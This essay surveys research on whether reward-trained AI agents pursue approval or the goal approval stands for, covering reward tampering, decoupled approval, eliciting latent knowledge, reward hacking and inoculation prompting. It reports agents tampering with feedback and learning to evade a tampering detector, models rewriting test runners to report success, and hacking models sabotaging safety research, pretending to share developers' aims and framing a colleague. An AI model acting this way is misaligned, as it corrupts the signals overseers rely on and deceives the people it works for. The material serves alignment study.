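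Some sources of evidence meet this condition more easily than others. Stories can describe almost any situation, and a supervisor in the lab can evaluate situations the agent is not in, but watching a person act mainly provides information about the states the person could reach next. In an example from Everitt and colleagues, a cooperative inverse reinforcement learning agent always misperceives what the human does in a certain state, concludes that the human wants to be there, and stays forever.

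The theorem assumes that corruption depends on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. A broken sensor in the shower fits, but the sales manager's mistake about March does not, because the manager will give the same wrong answer wherever the assistant asks.

Decoupled feedback could also help with the magic box. While the camera is working normally, someone could tell the agent that a world with a covered camera is bad even if the camera sees a 1. If the agent trusts the message, that counts against the hypothesis that the number the camera sees is what matters. But the message is also a signal, and the agent might decide that receiving favorable messages is what matters. The agent still has to start with an assumption about which channels report on the world.

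### Decoupled approval

*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) turns this idea into a training algorithm that works with neural networks. The agent is approval-directed, so it relies on a supervisor to consider an action's long-term consequences. The algorithm repeats the following steps.

1. The agent observes the current state $s$.
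2. It draws an action $a$ from its policy and separately draws a query $k$, which is also an action, from the same policy.
3. It carries out $a$ but asks the supervisor to evaluate $k$.
4. The world moves to a new state $s'$, and the agent receives an approval score $\tilde d$, which its action may have corrupted.
5. Training changes the probability of $k$ according to the score:

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, \tilde d\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(k \mid s).$$

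This is the REINFORCE rule with the query in place of the action taken. The proof assumes that corruption adds the same amount to the score for every query, so that $\tilde d = \delta(s, k) + c_{s'}$, where $\delta$ is the supervisor's real approval. The agent draws $a$ and $k$ independently, so the corruption that $a$ causes is equally likely to raise the score of any query, and its effect on the update averages out to zero.

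Suppose the agent can either work, which has a real approval of 1, or press a button, which has a real approval of 0 but adds 10 to any score given in that step. If the agent is always scored on the action it just took, working scores 1 and pressing the button scores 10, so it learns to press the button. Decoupled approval instead scores an action chosen independently of the one the agent takes. If the agent initially presses the button half the time, this adds an average of 5 to the score for either action. Working then scores 6 on average and pressing the button scores 5, so training favors work.

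Uesato and colleagues tested this in a simulated 3D world where the agent collects apples. Small apples are worth 1, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10. The distance between two blocks encodes the agent's feedback, so the agent can change its feedback by pushing them. They counted an episode as tampering if the observed feedback ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10.

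| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Standard, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on rewards it could not affect | 6% | 14.8 |

The last agent had no reason to tamper, so its 6% roughly measures accidental collisions, and decoupled approval matched it. A version based on Q-learning, which estimates the value of each action, reduced tampering from 26% to 12%. The approval agents without decoupling threw or carried blocks they came across on the way to the apples, but didn't go looking for them.

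The detector had caught every case of tampering by a separate agent that had not trained against it. The agent that did train against it eventually learned to move each block a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector's cutoff.

Most of the improvement over standard reinforcement learning came from using approval one step at a time, and decoupling accounts only for the drop from 18% to 6%. The approval scores came from a network that Uesato and colleagues had already trained on the true rewards, so the agents had a nearly ideal supervisor. Decoupling could make real people's approval less accurate, since they would have to judge actions whose results they never see.

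Uesato and colleagues consider their assumption about corruption too strong for many real settings. Some actions are self-aggrandizing, meaning they raise approval specifically for themselves. If the sales assistant persuades the manager that good reports are always optimistic, the manager will later approve of queries about optimistic reports, and training will favor them. The assistant would also still learn to write the false March report, as any approval-directed agent would. Decoupled approval keeps training from rewarding some kinds of tampering, but it gives the agent no evidence about whether the intended goal was approval or an accurate report.

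### True answers and believable answers

The same ambiguity can arise when developers ask a model to report information it has. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), describes a hypothetical model trained to predict what cameras and other sensors will show. Developers use it to search for actions that it predicts will have good results. Some of those actions would tamper with the cameras, so that the predicted video looks fine even though something terrible has happened. The model may have information about the tampering that the video doesn't show.

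Suppose a camera watches a diamond on a pedestal, and a model called the predictor predicts what the camera will see. Developers train a second model, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?", using cases where people are confident of the answer. The reporter could become a direct translator, which honestly reports what the predictor represents about the world, or a human simulator, which gives the answer a person would believe after seeing the video. Both answer every training question correctly as long as people's confident answers are right. If a thief then takes the diamond and puts up a screen showing a film of it, the direct translator answers no and the human simulator answers yes.

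Training might favor the human simulator if it is simpler or faster to run than the direct translator. The translator must relate the predictor's representation of the world to a human one, which *ARC's first technical report* (Alignment Research Center) describes as the core difficulty. The simulator needs only the predicted video and a model of how people interpret it.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for ways to make training favor the direct translator. Its *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in awards, and groups most of the proposals by the counterexamples that defeat them.

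| Proposed remedy | How training could still produce a human simulator |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | It uses the state as a random seed to choose among the situations that a person would consider possible |
| Penalize reporters that would help predict what people believe | Its model of people is scrambled so that nothing else can use it |
| Reward answers that help another AI | It hides information in its phrasing, or in answers nobody can check, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon |
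| Require similar answers when the internal state is similar | The predictor may store facts as sentences, where adding "not" is a small change with a large effect |
| Penalize using many parts of the predictor | Working out what people will believe may take fewer parts than working out the truth |
| Edit the predictor's state and check that the answers remain plausible | It detects the edit and simulates a person who has been told about the change |
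| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may start using a new way of representing the world, and simulating people may be the easiest way to cover it |

The requirement for similar answers was motivated by cases like a series of robberies in which the thief puts up the screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. A direct translator's answers would hardly change from one attempt to the next, while a human simulator would suddenly switch from saying the diamond is gone to saying it is safe. The remedy fails because developers have no reliable way to use the predictor's internal state to measure how much the world has changed.

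These counterexamples show that the remedies aren't guaranteed to work. Nearly all of the counterexamples assume that simulating a person is easier than translating directly, so they don't show that real networks become human simulators. Some need further assumptions. For example, one proposal would compress the predictor's state until it could be used to answer questions but not to work out what a person would believe. ARC's counterexample uses a compressor that simulates a person, and ARC is not sure that such a compressor could run in practice.

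Later experiments suggest that models often have relevant knowledge before they reliably express it. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) cites Kadavath and colleagues, who found that language models can estimate whether their own answers are correct and that larger models do this better. It also cites Burns and colleagues, who found, without using labeled answers, patterns in models' internal activity that track the truth. But where people already know the answers, a pattern that tracks the truth looks the same as one that tracks human belief. Researchers would need cases where people are confidently wrong to tell the two patterns apart.

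*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* proposes training a language model under oversight of varying quality, telling it how good the oversight is, and then asking it at deployment to answer as if for an ideal evaluator. ARC had considered a similar proposal, in which developers label each training answer with how careful its judge was and then ask for an answer with a label indicating a more careful judge than any in the data. ARC objected that the model could learn to imitate the process that produced the labeled answers. Since that process never produced an answer with the new label, the model might treat the label as an error and infer what kind of mistake had caused it.

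## Which kind of agent should training be expected to produce?

When feedback fits both goals, the training process determines which one an agent acquires. Reward can favor approval-seeking over target-seeking only on tasks where the two earn different scores. It also acts only on behavior the model tries, so the result depends partly on the habits and knowledge the model starts with.

### Why reward might not become the goal

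Turner (2022) argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* that trained agents probably won't care mainly about reward. Turner defines a "reward optimizer" as an agent that reliably chooses getting reward without doing the task over doing the task without getting reward, as the approval-seeking sales assistant does.

Suppose a trainer presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. The robot's network is presumably processing the trash, the can and its own arm at that moment, so the reward strengthens routines for handling trash. The reward would strengthen a plan to make the trainer press the button only if that plan was already affecting the robot's actions. If the robot later works out what the button does, its training has given it no reason to act on that knowledge. It may even have a reason not to press the button itself, because doing so would reinforce button-pressing,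 and a robot that cares about putting trash away could foresee that it would then put away less.

Training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally for anything that always accompanies reward. If an agent gets reward only for reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, then training also selects for reaching red objects. Some theorems guarantee a reward-maximizing policy, but they require the agent to explore thoroughly, and a real agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

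Turner does expect agents to develop some weaker, secondary interest in reward. A note added in 2023 limits the essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly and don't plan with a model of the world. The essay also leaves open what happens when training starts from a pretrained language model, as it does for today's assistants.

### Planning, inference and prior knowledge

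In the discussion under Turner's essay, Paul Christiano replied that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually do better by choosing whatever it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task, so training should favor reward-seeking over time. Steven Byrnes answered that an agent might come to want the task completed early on, before it had explored enough to learn where reward and task completion diverge. Lukas Finnveden thought this plausible if the two diverged only when the agent seized control of its reward. But he argued that with human raters, an agent can almost always do slightly better by thinking about what they will rate highly. Byrnes agreed, other things being equal, but said that other pressures in training could outweigh a slightly higher reward.

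A simplified calculation shows where they disagree. Suppose approval-seeking controls the policy on a fraction $x$ of tasks and target-seeking controls it on the rest, and that a single adjustable number $z$ sets $x$ through the standard logistic function. If the two earn average rewards $r_A$ and $r_T$, the REINFORCE rule changes $z$ on average by

$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z] = \alpha\, x(1-x)(r_A - r_T).$$

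If one task in twenty has a faulty test that only the approval-seeker passes, the difference in reward is 0.05. With $x = 0.5$, the average change is $0.0125\alpha$. With $x = 0.001$, it is about 250 times smaller. Christiano and Finnveden emphasize the difference in reward, while Turner's argument depends on $x$ starting close to zero.

In *Model-based RL, Desires, Brains, Wireheading*, Byrnes explains why an agent that plans by predicting its own reward need not pursue that reward. Such an agent learns a model of the world and estimates the value of each thing in it. When the agent gets more reward than it predicted, the learning rule raises the value of whatever the agent was representing at the time. For example, a child who eats candy comes to value candy. The child may later learn that certain brain signals accompany the same reward, but candy already predicts that reward, so it is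 no longer surprising and doesn't raise the value of the signals. The learning rule may also credit things that come slightly before the reward. Byrnes expects the agent to have a weak drive for reward that competes with its other desires.

A policy can also learn to track reward when the training algorithm does no planning. Suppose a network chooses between two levers, and only the left one gives reward. A network that receives no inputs learns to pull the left lever, and if the reward later moves to the right lever, it keeps pulling left until further training changes it. But if a network with memory receives a record of its past rewards, and the rewarded lever changes often during training, it can learn to switch levers after a few failures. It will then switch even with its parameters frozen. This network responds to reward, but it could be seeking reward or using it as evidence about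 which lever is good.

Language models also differ from Turner's robot because they have read about rewards, graders and cheating before reinforcement learning begins. In preliminary work, Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, found that training on documents about the tendency of Anthropic's model Claude to reward hack could raise or lower the rate of hacking, even though the documents contained no demonstrations. Yudelson and Ivanov, in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, trained the open model GPT-OSS-120B on coding tasks with loopholes. Without being told about them, the model found the first loopholes fairly easily and often wrote "let's cheat" before using them. For models like this, $x$ may not start close to zero.

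### The behavioral selection model

Mallen and Shlegeris predict a model's motives by working out how much each motive would increase its own influence over the model's behavior. They draw a causal graph for a coding agent whose reward is the number of tests it passes plus a score from a reward model, another AI model that rates the agent's work.

The graph starts with the agent's actions, which affect whether its code passes the correct tests, whether it passes any erroneous tests, and how the reward model scores it. Together these determine the reward for the episode, meaning the current task. Higher reward gives more influence to whatever computations chose the actions, and that influence lasts into deployment, where it has further consequences such as long-term power. The graph also has a side branch, where the training system writes the reward to a log file that has no effect on training.

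A motive is fit to the extent that acting on it leads to influence in deployment. Suppose one test is wrong, so that correct code fails it.

| What the agent wants | Place on the graph | What it does about the erroneous test | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on this task | Direct cause of influence | Passes it | Maximal |
| Influence in deployment | The influence itself | Passes it so that training reinforces it | Maximal |
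| As many paperclips as possible in the long run | Consequence of influence | Passes it so that it can make paperclips later | Maximal if it plans well |
| To pass every test and please the reward model | Causes of reward | Passes it | Maximal if it balances the two correctly |
| A high number in the log file | Side effect of reward | Passes it, unless it can edit the log | Maximal only while it can't edit the log |
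| Correct code | Cause of some of the reward | Fails it | Lower |

The first four motives produce the same behavior on this task, so reward cannot distinguish them. An agent that wants paperclips behaves well in training to gain the influence it needs to make them, while an agent that wants to pass tests doesn't have to think about influence. Only the target-seeker loses reward, and it loses more as the tests and the reward model get worse.

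Which of the equally fit motives appears then depends on what else training favors. A single goal that applies everywhere may take fewer parameters to represent than several narrow ones, and it can guide the agent on unfamiliar tasks. Narrow habits are faster to run, however, and if developers use only a few kinds of reward, a few habits might earn all of it. Many possible long-term goals would lead an agent to seek influence, which is sometimes given as a reason to expect one of them, but their number matters only if training is reasonably likely to produce each one. Long-term goals also require an extra step of reasoning from the goal to the reward. If training never exercises the circuitry that would make the agent stop pursuing reward, that circuitry may degrade, leaving an agent that simply seeks reward.

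Current models also fall short of maximal fitness. Many finish training without using reward hacks that would have increased their reward, because they never tried them. Similarly, a target-seeker can survive if its rivals seldom appear. Mallen and Shlegeris acknowledge that their model would be of little use if motives depended heavily on the order in which a system learned things. For example, an agent caught hacking early might never try a subtler hack that would have worked.

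### Fitness-seekers

Redwood Research uses "fitness-seeker" for an agent that wants influence in deployment, or something that closely causes it. The best-known example wants reward on the current episode, where an episode is a group of actions that share a reward. If developers reward a model separately for confessing to a hack, the confession is a separate episode, so an agent that wanted only the current episode's reward would have no reason to protect the reward from the hack when it confesses.

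Another fitness-seeker cares about the return on each action, which is the sum of the rewards that follow it, with later rewards discounted by a factor $\gamma$:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

Language-model training usually gives one undiscounted reward at the end of an episode, so every action has the same return. An agent that seeks a high return on each action therefore behaves like one that seeks reward on the episode. If developers score actions separately, the agent may choose an action that raises that action's score but lowers the scores of others.

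An influence-seeker wants to act in deployment, and it will give up reward to get there. Suppose developers truthfully offer an agent control of its own reward inside an isolated computer. An agent that wants reward on the current episode sets the reward to the maximum, even if it expects the developers to remove that tendency afterwards. An influence-seeker declines because it would lose its place in deployment if it accepted. An influence-seeker might develop from an agent that sought influence for some further goal and gradually lost that goal. It might also appear after developers repeatedly train against visible reward-seeking.

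Redwood Research's list also includes an assistant that wants to do what its user intends but has learned to believe that users want whatever gets rewarded. This is a target-seeker with a bad evidence model. It would mostly act like a reward-seeker, but might behave better if someone convinced it that the user wanted something else.

### Can reward train reward-seeking away?

In a list of open problems, Apollo Research hypothesizes that reward-seeking is hard to remove from a capable model, because developers can't reward a model for not trying to get high reward. For example, an approval-seeking sales assistant would stop flattering the manager once it learned that flattery lowered its approval, but it would still be seeking approval. In the formula above, better grading can reduce $r_A - r_T$ to zero, but it can't make the difference negative as long as the approval-seeker knows what earns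 reward and can do it. Imperfect grading keeps the difference positive. Apollo Research's finding that training on reward hacks can increase reward-seeking fits this account.

The hypothesis is persuasive for a well-informed agent, but real agents can be wrong about who grades them. If the assistant flatters the manager while an auditor secretly rates the reports, it would get higher ratings by being honest. Repeated surprises of this kind might make the assistant more honest, but they might also teach it to find out who is grading. Thinking about the grader also takes extra reasoning, so a penalty on long reasoning could favor a model that goes straight to the task.

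Developers can also change a model without relying on reward. They can train it on documents or examples, and they can discard models that fail tests kept out of training, although an influence-seeker will try to pass those tests. The hypothesis therefore gives a good reason to doubt that more reward will remove reward-seeking, but it doesn't rule out removing it by other means.

### What target-seeking needs

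Training is most likely to produce a target-seeker if the starting model already represents the intended target and tends to act on it. The reward should also follow the target on nearly every task where the model might discover a difference between the two. The tasks must vary enough to separate the target from other things that accompany it. For example, the sales assistant needs to see months in which the ledger contradicts the manager's expectations and to receive approval for following the ledger.

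The coin-collecting agent shows what can happen without that variety. In training, its coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) reports that when researchers moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. Agents made this mistake less often when more of the training levels had coins in random places. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could also find coins placed elsewhere. In this simple game, training had to include coins away from the end wall, but not in every possible position.

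*CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained in the standard way got the coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The extra 3.63 percentage points might only reflect skill at avoiding monsters and lava, so the success rate alone doesn't show whether the agent was seeking the coin. In one level, the trained agent reached the right-hand wall and kept jumping against it while a coin lay in view behind it. Trinh and Nguyen (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, found signs that such an agent's internal state does not represent the coin. The agent had apparently learned to seek neither the coin nor reward. These findings are weak evidence about language models, because language models can reason about their graders.

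Some evidence suggests that developers can improve a language model's alignment, meaning how well it behaves as they intend, before reinforcement learning. Anthropic reports that training a model on generated documents did this, and that the improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning. The documents resembled ordinary pretraining text and did not demonstrate the desired behavior.

### When training rewards hacking

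MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when a language model learns to hack in the production coding environments that Anthropic uses to train its commercial models. Golechha, Black and Bloom, who reproduced the design at the UK AI Security Institute, describe it in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. In one version, the researchers told the model about possible hacks in the prompt. In the other, they taught it about the hacks beforehand by training it on generated documents, a method called synthetic document finetuning. The model then practiced coding tasks where the hacks worked. For example, it could end the program before the tests ran, or create an object that compared as equal to any expected answer. The researchers then tested the model in unrelated situations.

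The models that learned to hack also cooperated with malicious users, sabotaged safety research and pretended to share their developers' aims. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, because training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to a much broader range of it. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that further safety training reduced misbehavior in the study's chat tests to zero, but that up to 70% of the original effect remained in tests where the model acted as an agent.

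A desire for reward doesn't easily explain this pattern, because sabotaging safety research earned the models nothing on their coding tasks. MacDiarmid and colleagues propose that the models learned from pretraining text to associate reward hacking with misalignment. Golechha and colleagues describe the possible step as one from "I am a model doing bad things" to "I am a bad model".

Open models gave less consistent results. Golechha and colleagues trained four models of 7 to 120 billion parameters. All of them learned to hack when the prompt described the hacks, but even the most affected of these prompted runs had average misalignment rates of only about 4% to 6%. The highest average among models that learned from documents alone was 12.8%. Much of that came from a test in which a trading assistant could frame a colleague for breaking the rules, which one model did in 65% of trials.

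Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS-120B and another open model, Kimi K2.5, on a more varied set of hackable tasks, without giving them documents or hints about the hacks. GPT-OSS-120B learned to replace a program that ran the tests with one that always reported success. After training, the models also hacked more often in unfamiliar environments, including a chess task where they could cheat. But they showed almost no broad misalignment, and they often missed reward that a little exploration would have found. In a number-guessing task, they took the highest-reward action when they came across it but rarely looked for it.

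Yudelson and Ivanov conclude that the models had learned a set of tricks and a mild tendency to use them, not a general drive for reward. They caution that their training may have been too weak and that nearly all of it involved software. Their results and those from the coin agent make a single consistent motive look less likely than one might expect from theory alone, at least at this scale of training.

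### Telling the model that the hack is permitted

Inoculation prompting is a way to train a model on flawed rewards without teaching it to disregard its developers. Anthropic describes the method as asking explicitly for the unwanted behavior in the training prompts and using ordinary prompts afterwards. If the prompt gives passing the tests as the only goal, a model can hack an erroneous test and still be following instructions. Target-seeking can then earn as much reward as approval-seeking, which removes the difference between $r_A$ and $r_T$. Dubiński and colleagues report that the method reduced emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues. Anthropic has since begun using it to train Claude.

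Later results are mixed. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small models hacked nearly every time when a sentence in the training prompt encouraged it, and almost never once the sentence was removed. Golechha and colleagues found no clear benefit from inoculation prompts in one of their open models, and its highest misalignment rates on two important tests came from runs that used them. When Yudelson and Ivanov instead told a model that hacking was evil and forbidden, it briefly hacked less, then resumed hacking without becoming broadly misaligned.

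In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) gave Llama-3.3-70B 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and scored it on ten measures of misalignment. With an inoculation prompt, models that hacked scored about the same as models that had never learned to hack. Jose and Stastny then tried giving permission in advance by training the model on about 56,000 documents that described hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to defend this view even in adversarial debates. But after reinforcement learning, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for runs with neither the documents nor an inoculation prompt.

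When documents linked hacking to consequentialist ethical reasoning, that link did carry over to the model's later behavior. Jose and Stastny suggest that documents can create a new association more easily than override an old one, though they tested only one model and one training environment. A model's statements about hacking before training may therefore be a poor predictor of how hacking during training will change it.

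Inoculation can also leave misbehavior that appears only in some contexts. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to write insecure code under a prompt that called it a malicious, evil assistant. It behaved much better without that prompt, but harmless prompts such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" could bring the misbehavior back. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions, then repeated the inoculation prompt while asking about other things. It gave misaligned answers 21.6% of the time after training on another model's answers and 11.6% after training on its own. Including written reasoning in the training data also helped, reducing the rate from 18.4% to 3.1% for another model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Anthropic's reinforcement learning uses the model's own answers and includes reasoning, which may be why inoculation worked better there. Dubiński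 and colleagues did not test this directly, because they used supervised training on fixed examples.

All of these experiments measured hacking or misalignment, and a model can do less of both while still choosing its actions for approval. Apollo Research expects inoculation to slow the growth of reward-seeking during training but not to stop it. Inoculation might speed that growth if the model had not noticed any conflict between the reward and what its developers wanted, presumably because the prompt would point the conflict out.

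## What would the two kinds of agent do differently?

To test an agent's motive, we need a situation in which seeking approval and seeking what approval indicates lead to different actions. Philosophers described several such situations for people long before anyone trained a machine with rewards, and their ideas apply to artificial agents with some changes.

### Praise and praiseworthiness

In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments*, Adam Smith separates the love of praise from the love of praiseworthiness. Someone who loves praise wants others to think well of them, while someone who loves praiseworthiness wants to deserve praise even if nobody ever gives it.

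The two kinds of agent differ in whether they enjoy undeserved praise. Smith says that a person who praises us for something we did not do "applauds not us, but another person", and he expects a woman who wears makeup to get little pleasure from compliments on her complexion. A vain person enjoys such praise anyway, like a liar who impresses the company with invented adventures. Smith also says that someone who has acted well takes comfort in it even if nobody will ever find out. He adds that people whom nobody suspected have sometimes confessed to terrible crimes, which brought them blame they could easily have avoided.

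Smith's most useful case is a litigant who has bribed all the judges, and so learns nothing from their unanimous verdict about who was in the right. A litigant who went to court only to find that out would have no reason to bribe anyone, but this one also wanted to win. Smith concludes that if we valued praise only as proof that we deserved it, we would never try to get it unfairly.

A person who wants only to deserve praise may still care a great deal about receiving it. According to Smith, the less certain we are of our own judgment, the more other people's judgments matter to us. A young poet can hardly tell whether a poem is beautiful, so criticism hurts. Racine gave up writing for the stage after *Phaedra* was received coolly. Two mathematicians Smith knew could be sure of their results and didn't seem to mind when the public ignored them. So an agent that pays close attention to approval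 may just be unsure of its work rather than seeking approval for its own sake.

David Hume, in *Of the love of fame*, gives two reasons why praise pleases us. We catch other people's feelings by sympathy, and we treat their judgment "as a kind of argument for what they affirm". We enjoy the approval of people we respect more than that of people we despise. If we had a basic instinct for fame, Hume argues, a fool's praise would please us as much as a wise person's. Plagiarists are a difficult case for him because they enjoy praise they know they don't deserve. He explains their pleasure as a kind of daydream, which they make more convincing by sharing in their admirers' feelings.

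Hume's argument doesn't quite rule out a desire for approval itself, since an approval-seeker can also prefer some judges to others. The sales assistant might ignore a well-informed accountant and try to please a careless manager because only the manager's ratings count. A test based on Hume's idea would have to vary a judge's knowledge separately from the judge's power.

### The experience machine

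Nozick (1974), in *The Experience Machine*, imagines a machine that can give people any experience they want. Someone in its tank could feel that they were writing a great novel or making a friend, without knowing it was an illusion. Nozick thinks we would refuse to plug in for life because we want to do things and be a certain kind of person, not only to experience it. In a later version of the argument, he describes someone who is proud of their art, although their friends and the critics only pretend to admire it. This person enjoys the admiration because they believe it is real, and they want it to be real.

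The argument targets hedonism, the view that only pleasure makes a person's life go well. If most people would refuse the machine, they seem to care about something besides pleasure. But in later surveys, people's answers depended heavily on how researchers asked the question.

Felipe De Brigard asked people to imagine learning that they were already in an experience machine and could leave it. Weijers (2013), in *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, later gave students Nozick's original scenario and several new ones. In one, a stranger called Boris has unknowingly spent half his life in a machine and had nearly all his best experiences there. He must now choose permanently between his life in the machine and his life outside it. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed this scenario so that both lives would be equally happy.

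| Study | Choice | Share choosing the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers | Plug in, or stay in reality | 16% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up in a maximum-security prison | 87% |
| De Brigard | Stay in the machine, or wake up as a millionaire in Monaco | 50% |
| Weijers | For Boris, a much more enjoyable life in the machine, or reality | 54.5% |
| Rowland | For Boris, an equally happy life in the machine, or reality | Just under 10% |

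De Brigard, in *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025), argues that people may refuse Nozick's machine because of risk aversion and status quo bias, a preference for things as they are. The size of that effect is uncertain because, as Weijers points out, only 24 people answered the prison version and De Brigard did not give Nozick's scenario to comparable groups. Some participants also reject the terms of the thought experiment, for example by worrying that the machine might break down. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* reports that about a third of those who refused in Weijers's study did this. Philosophers were about as likely as other people to make such mistakes.

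Rowland argues that people can value reality and still give it up for enough pleasure, which would explain why so many chose the machine over prison. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that Rowland's participants had no option to answer that Boris's two lives were equally good. But Rowland asked them to explain their choices, and only one of the 73 who chose reality said it made no difference.

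These surveys make the experience machine a weaker argument against hedonism, because a refusal can have causes other than valuing reality. But they don't show that people care only about experience. In *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, Arrieta Zefferino had participants choose for others. 42% treated a person's welfare as independent of what that person believed, 22% treated it as depending only on those beliefs, and 29% cared about both the beliefs and the reality.

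The surveys also measure different things. In *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, Stevenson (2018) argues that people answer by weighing trade-offs rather than by directly judging what is valuable. Someone who cares even slightly about reality will choose it when the two lives are equally happy, but when the machine offers more happiness, they will choose reality only if they care about it enough to give up the extra happiness.

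An assistant that cares partly about approval and partly about truth will tell the truth when a false report and a true one are equally likely to win approval, even if it puts a weight of 0.99 on approval. A test where both options are equally likely to win approval can therefore show whether an agent cares at all about what approval indicates. To find out how much it cares, researchers must vary how much approval it has to give up.

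### Five tests

The philosophers' cases suggest five tests that could apply to any agent trained by approval.

| Test | Approval-seeker | Target-seeker | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the agent's belief about what the judge rewards | Changes its work to match | Keeps doing what serves the target | The agent may infer that the target is different too |
| Reveal that past approval was mistaken | Repeats what the judge approved | Corrects its method | The agent may expect the judge to be stricter in future |
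| Remove the judge | Has no reason to keep up the quality of its work | Keeps trying to achieve the target | The agent may suspect a hidden judge or act from habit |
| Offer control of the signal | Accepts | Declines | The agent may fear punishment or misunderstand the signal |
| Let the agent give the judge information that would lower approval | Withholds it | Provides it if that serves the target | The judge may reward honesty |

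**Changing beliefs about the judge.** Suppose the sales assistant learns that the manager prefers rounded figures. An approval-seeker starts rounding, but a target-seeker might do the same if it thinks the manager knows what readers need. For example, suppose it initially assigns a probability of 0.5 to readers wanting rounded figures, and believes that managers and readers agree 90% of the time. Learning the manager's preference raises that probability to 0.9.

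Højmark and colleagues call this belief transfer, and it spoiled their early experiments. They trained one model to please OpenAI's leadership, then gave it documents in which EU law favored a certain coding style. The model concluded that the leadership must endorse EU law and adopted the style. To avoid this, they later gave the model conflicting information about what the grader rewards and what users or developers want.

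The test could also vary how much the agent knows about its own work, an idea suggested by Smith's comparison of poets and mathematicians. With a judge who approves 90% of good work and 20% of bad work, a thumbs down should lower the assistant's confidence that its work is good from 50% to about 11%, as before. If the assistant has checked the ledger and is 99% sure, the same thumbs down should lower its confidence only to about 93%. A target-seeker should therefore respond less to approval as its own evidence improves. An approval-seeker that expects the same verdict next time has equal reason to change its report in both cases.

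**Revealing a mistake.** Suppose the assistant learns that its February report counted returned goods as sales, and that the manager approved it without noticing. A target-seeker stops counting returns as sales, because the manager's failure to notice explains the approval, while an approval-seeker keeps the method that won approval. But if the manager reports the mistake, the approval-seeker will change its method too, because the manager will now be looking for the mistake. So the assistant should learn of the mistake from someone else, and should have good reason to think the manager is still satisfied.

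Researchers could also reveal that past disapproval was mistaken. A target-seeker should then return to the method that the judge disliked, while an approval-seeker should avoid it as long as the judge still dislikes it. This version may be harder to interpret, because a target-seeker that is unsure of its own abilities might also have good reason to give some weight to disapproval it thinks is wrong. Smith observes that false accusations hurt even sensible people who easily dismiss false praise, partly because nobody knows completely what they are capable of, so other people's distrust adds to a real doubt.

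**Removing the judge.** This is Smith's case of acting well when no one is watching. Højmark and colleagues note that when no grader is present, nothing ties a reward-seeker's behavior to what its developers intend. It might work carelessly, or it might carry on as before out of habit.

The agent must also believe that the judge has gone. Suppose careful work raises an approval-seeking assistant's chance of approval by 0.5 if someone is watching, and the assistant considers the extra effort worthwhile for any increase above 0.01. It will still work carefully if it thinks there is more than a 2% chance of a hidden judge. Approval might also come later, from someone who reads the records. Smith mentions people who gave their lives for fame they could enjoy only in imagination.

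A target-seeker may do worse work without a judge because it has lost a source of evidence. So it is better to measure whether the assistant still checks the ledger than whether its reports are correct.

**Offering control of the signal.** The assistant gets a chance to edit the ratings database, much as Smith's litigant could bribe the judges. A target-seeker has no use for a thumbs up that it gave itself, but it might still edit the database if it interprets the signal badly, like the chess agent that jammed its own sensor, or if high ratings would let it keep writing accurate reports. An approval-seeker might decline because it expects to be caught, or because it wants the manager's good opinion and doesn't care what the database records.

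These confounds are smaller if the offer is safe for the agent and affects nothing except the signal. But a target-seeker might then be indifferent to the offer and accept it arbitrarily. It would help if accepting the offer made the target slightly harder to achieve. For example, editing the database could use up time that the assistant needs to check the ledger.

**Giving the judge unwelcome information.** Smith writes that a wise person praised for something they did not do would feel obliged to correct the mistake at once. Suppose the assistant finds an error in a report that the manager is about to rate. Pointing out the error gives it a 60% chance of approval. Staying silent gives it a 95% chance if nobody else finds the error and no chance if someone does. An approval-seeker will disclose the error when it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 37%. If the manager rewards candor,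 it will also disclose the error when discovery is less likely.

A target-seeker doesn't always have a reason to tell the judge about an error. If it wants only accurate reports, it can fix the error without mentioning it. The test works better when the assistant can't correct the report without the manager's help, because a target-seeker would then have to speak up to get the report fixed.

### Why the results can mislead

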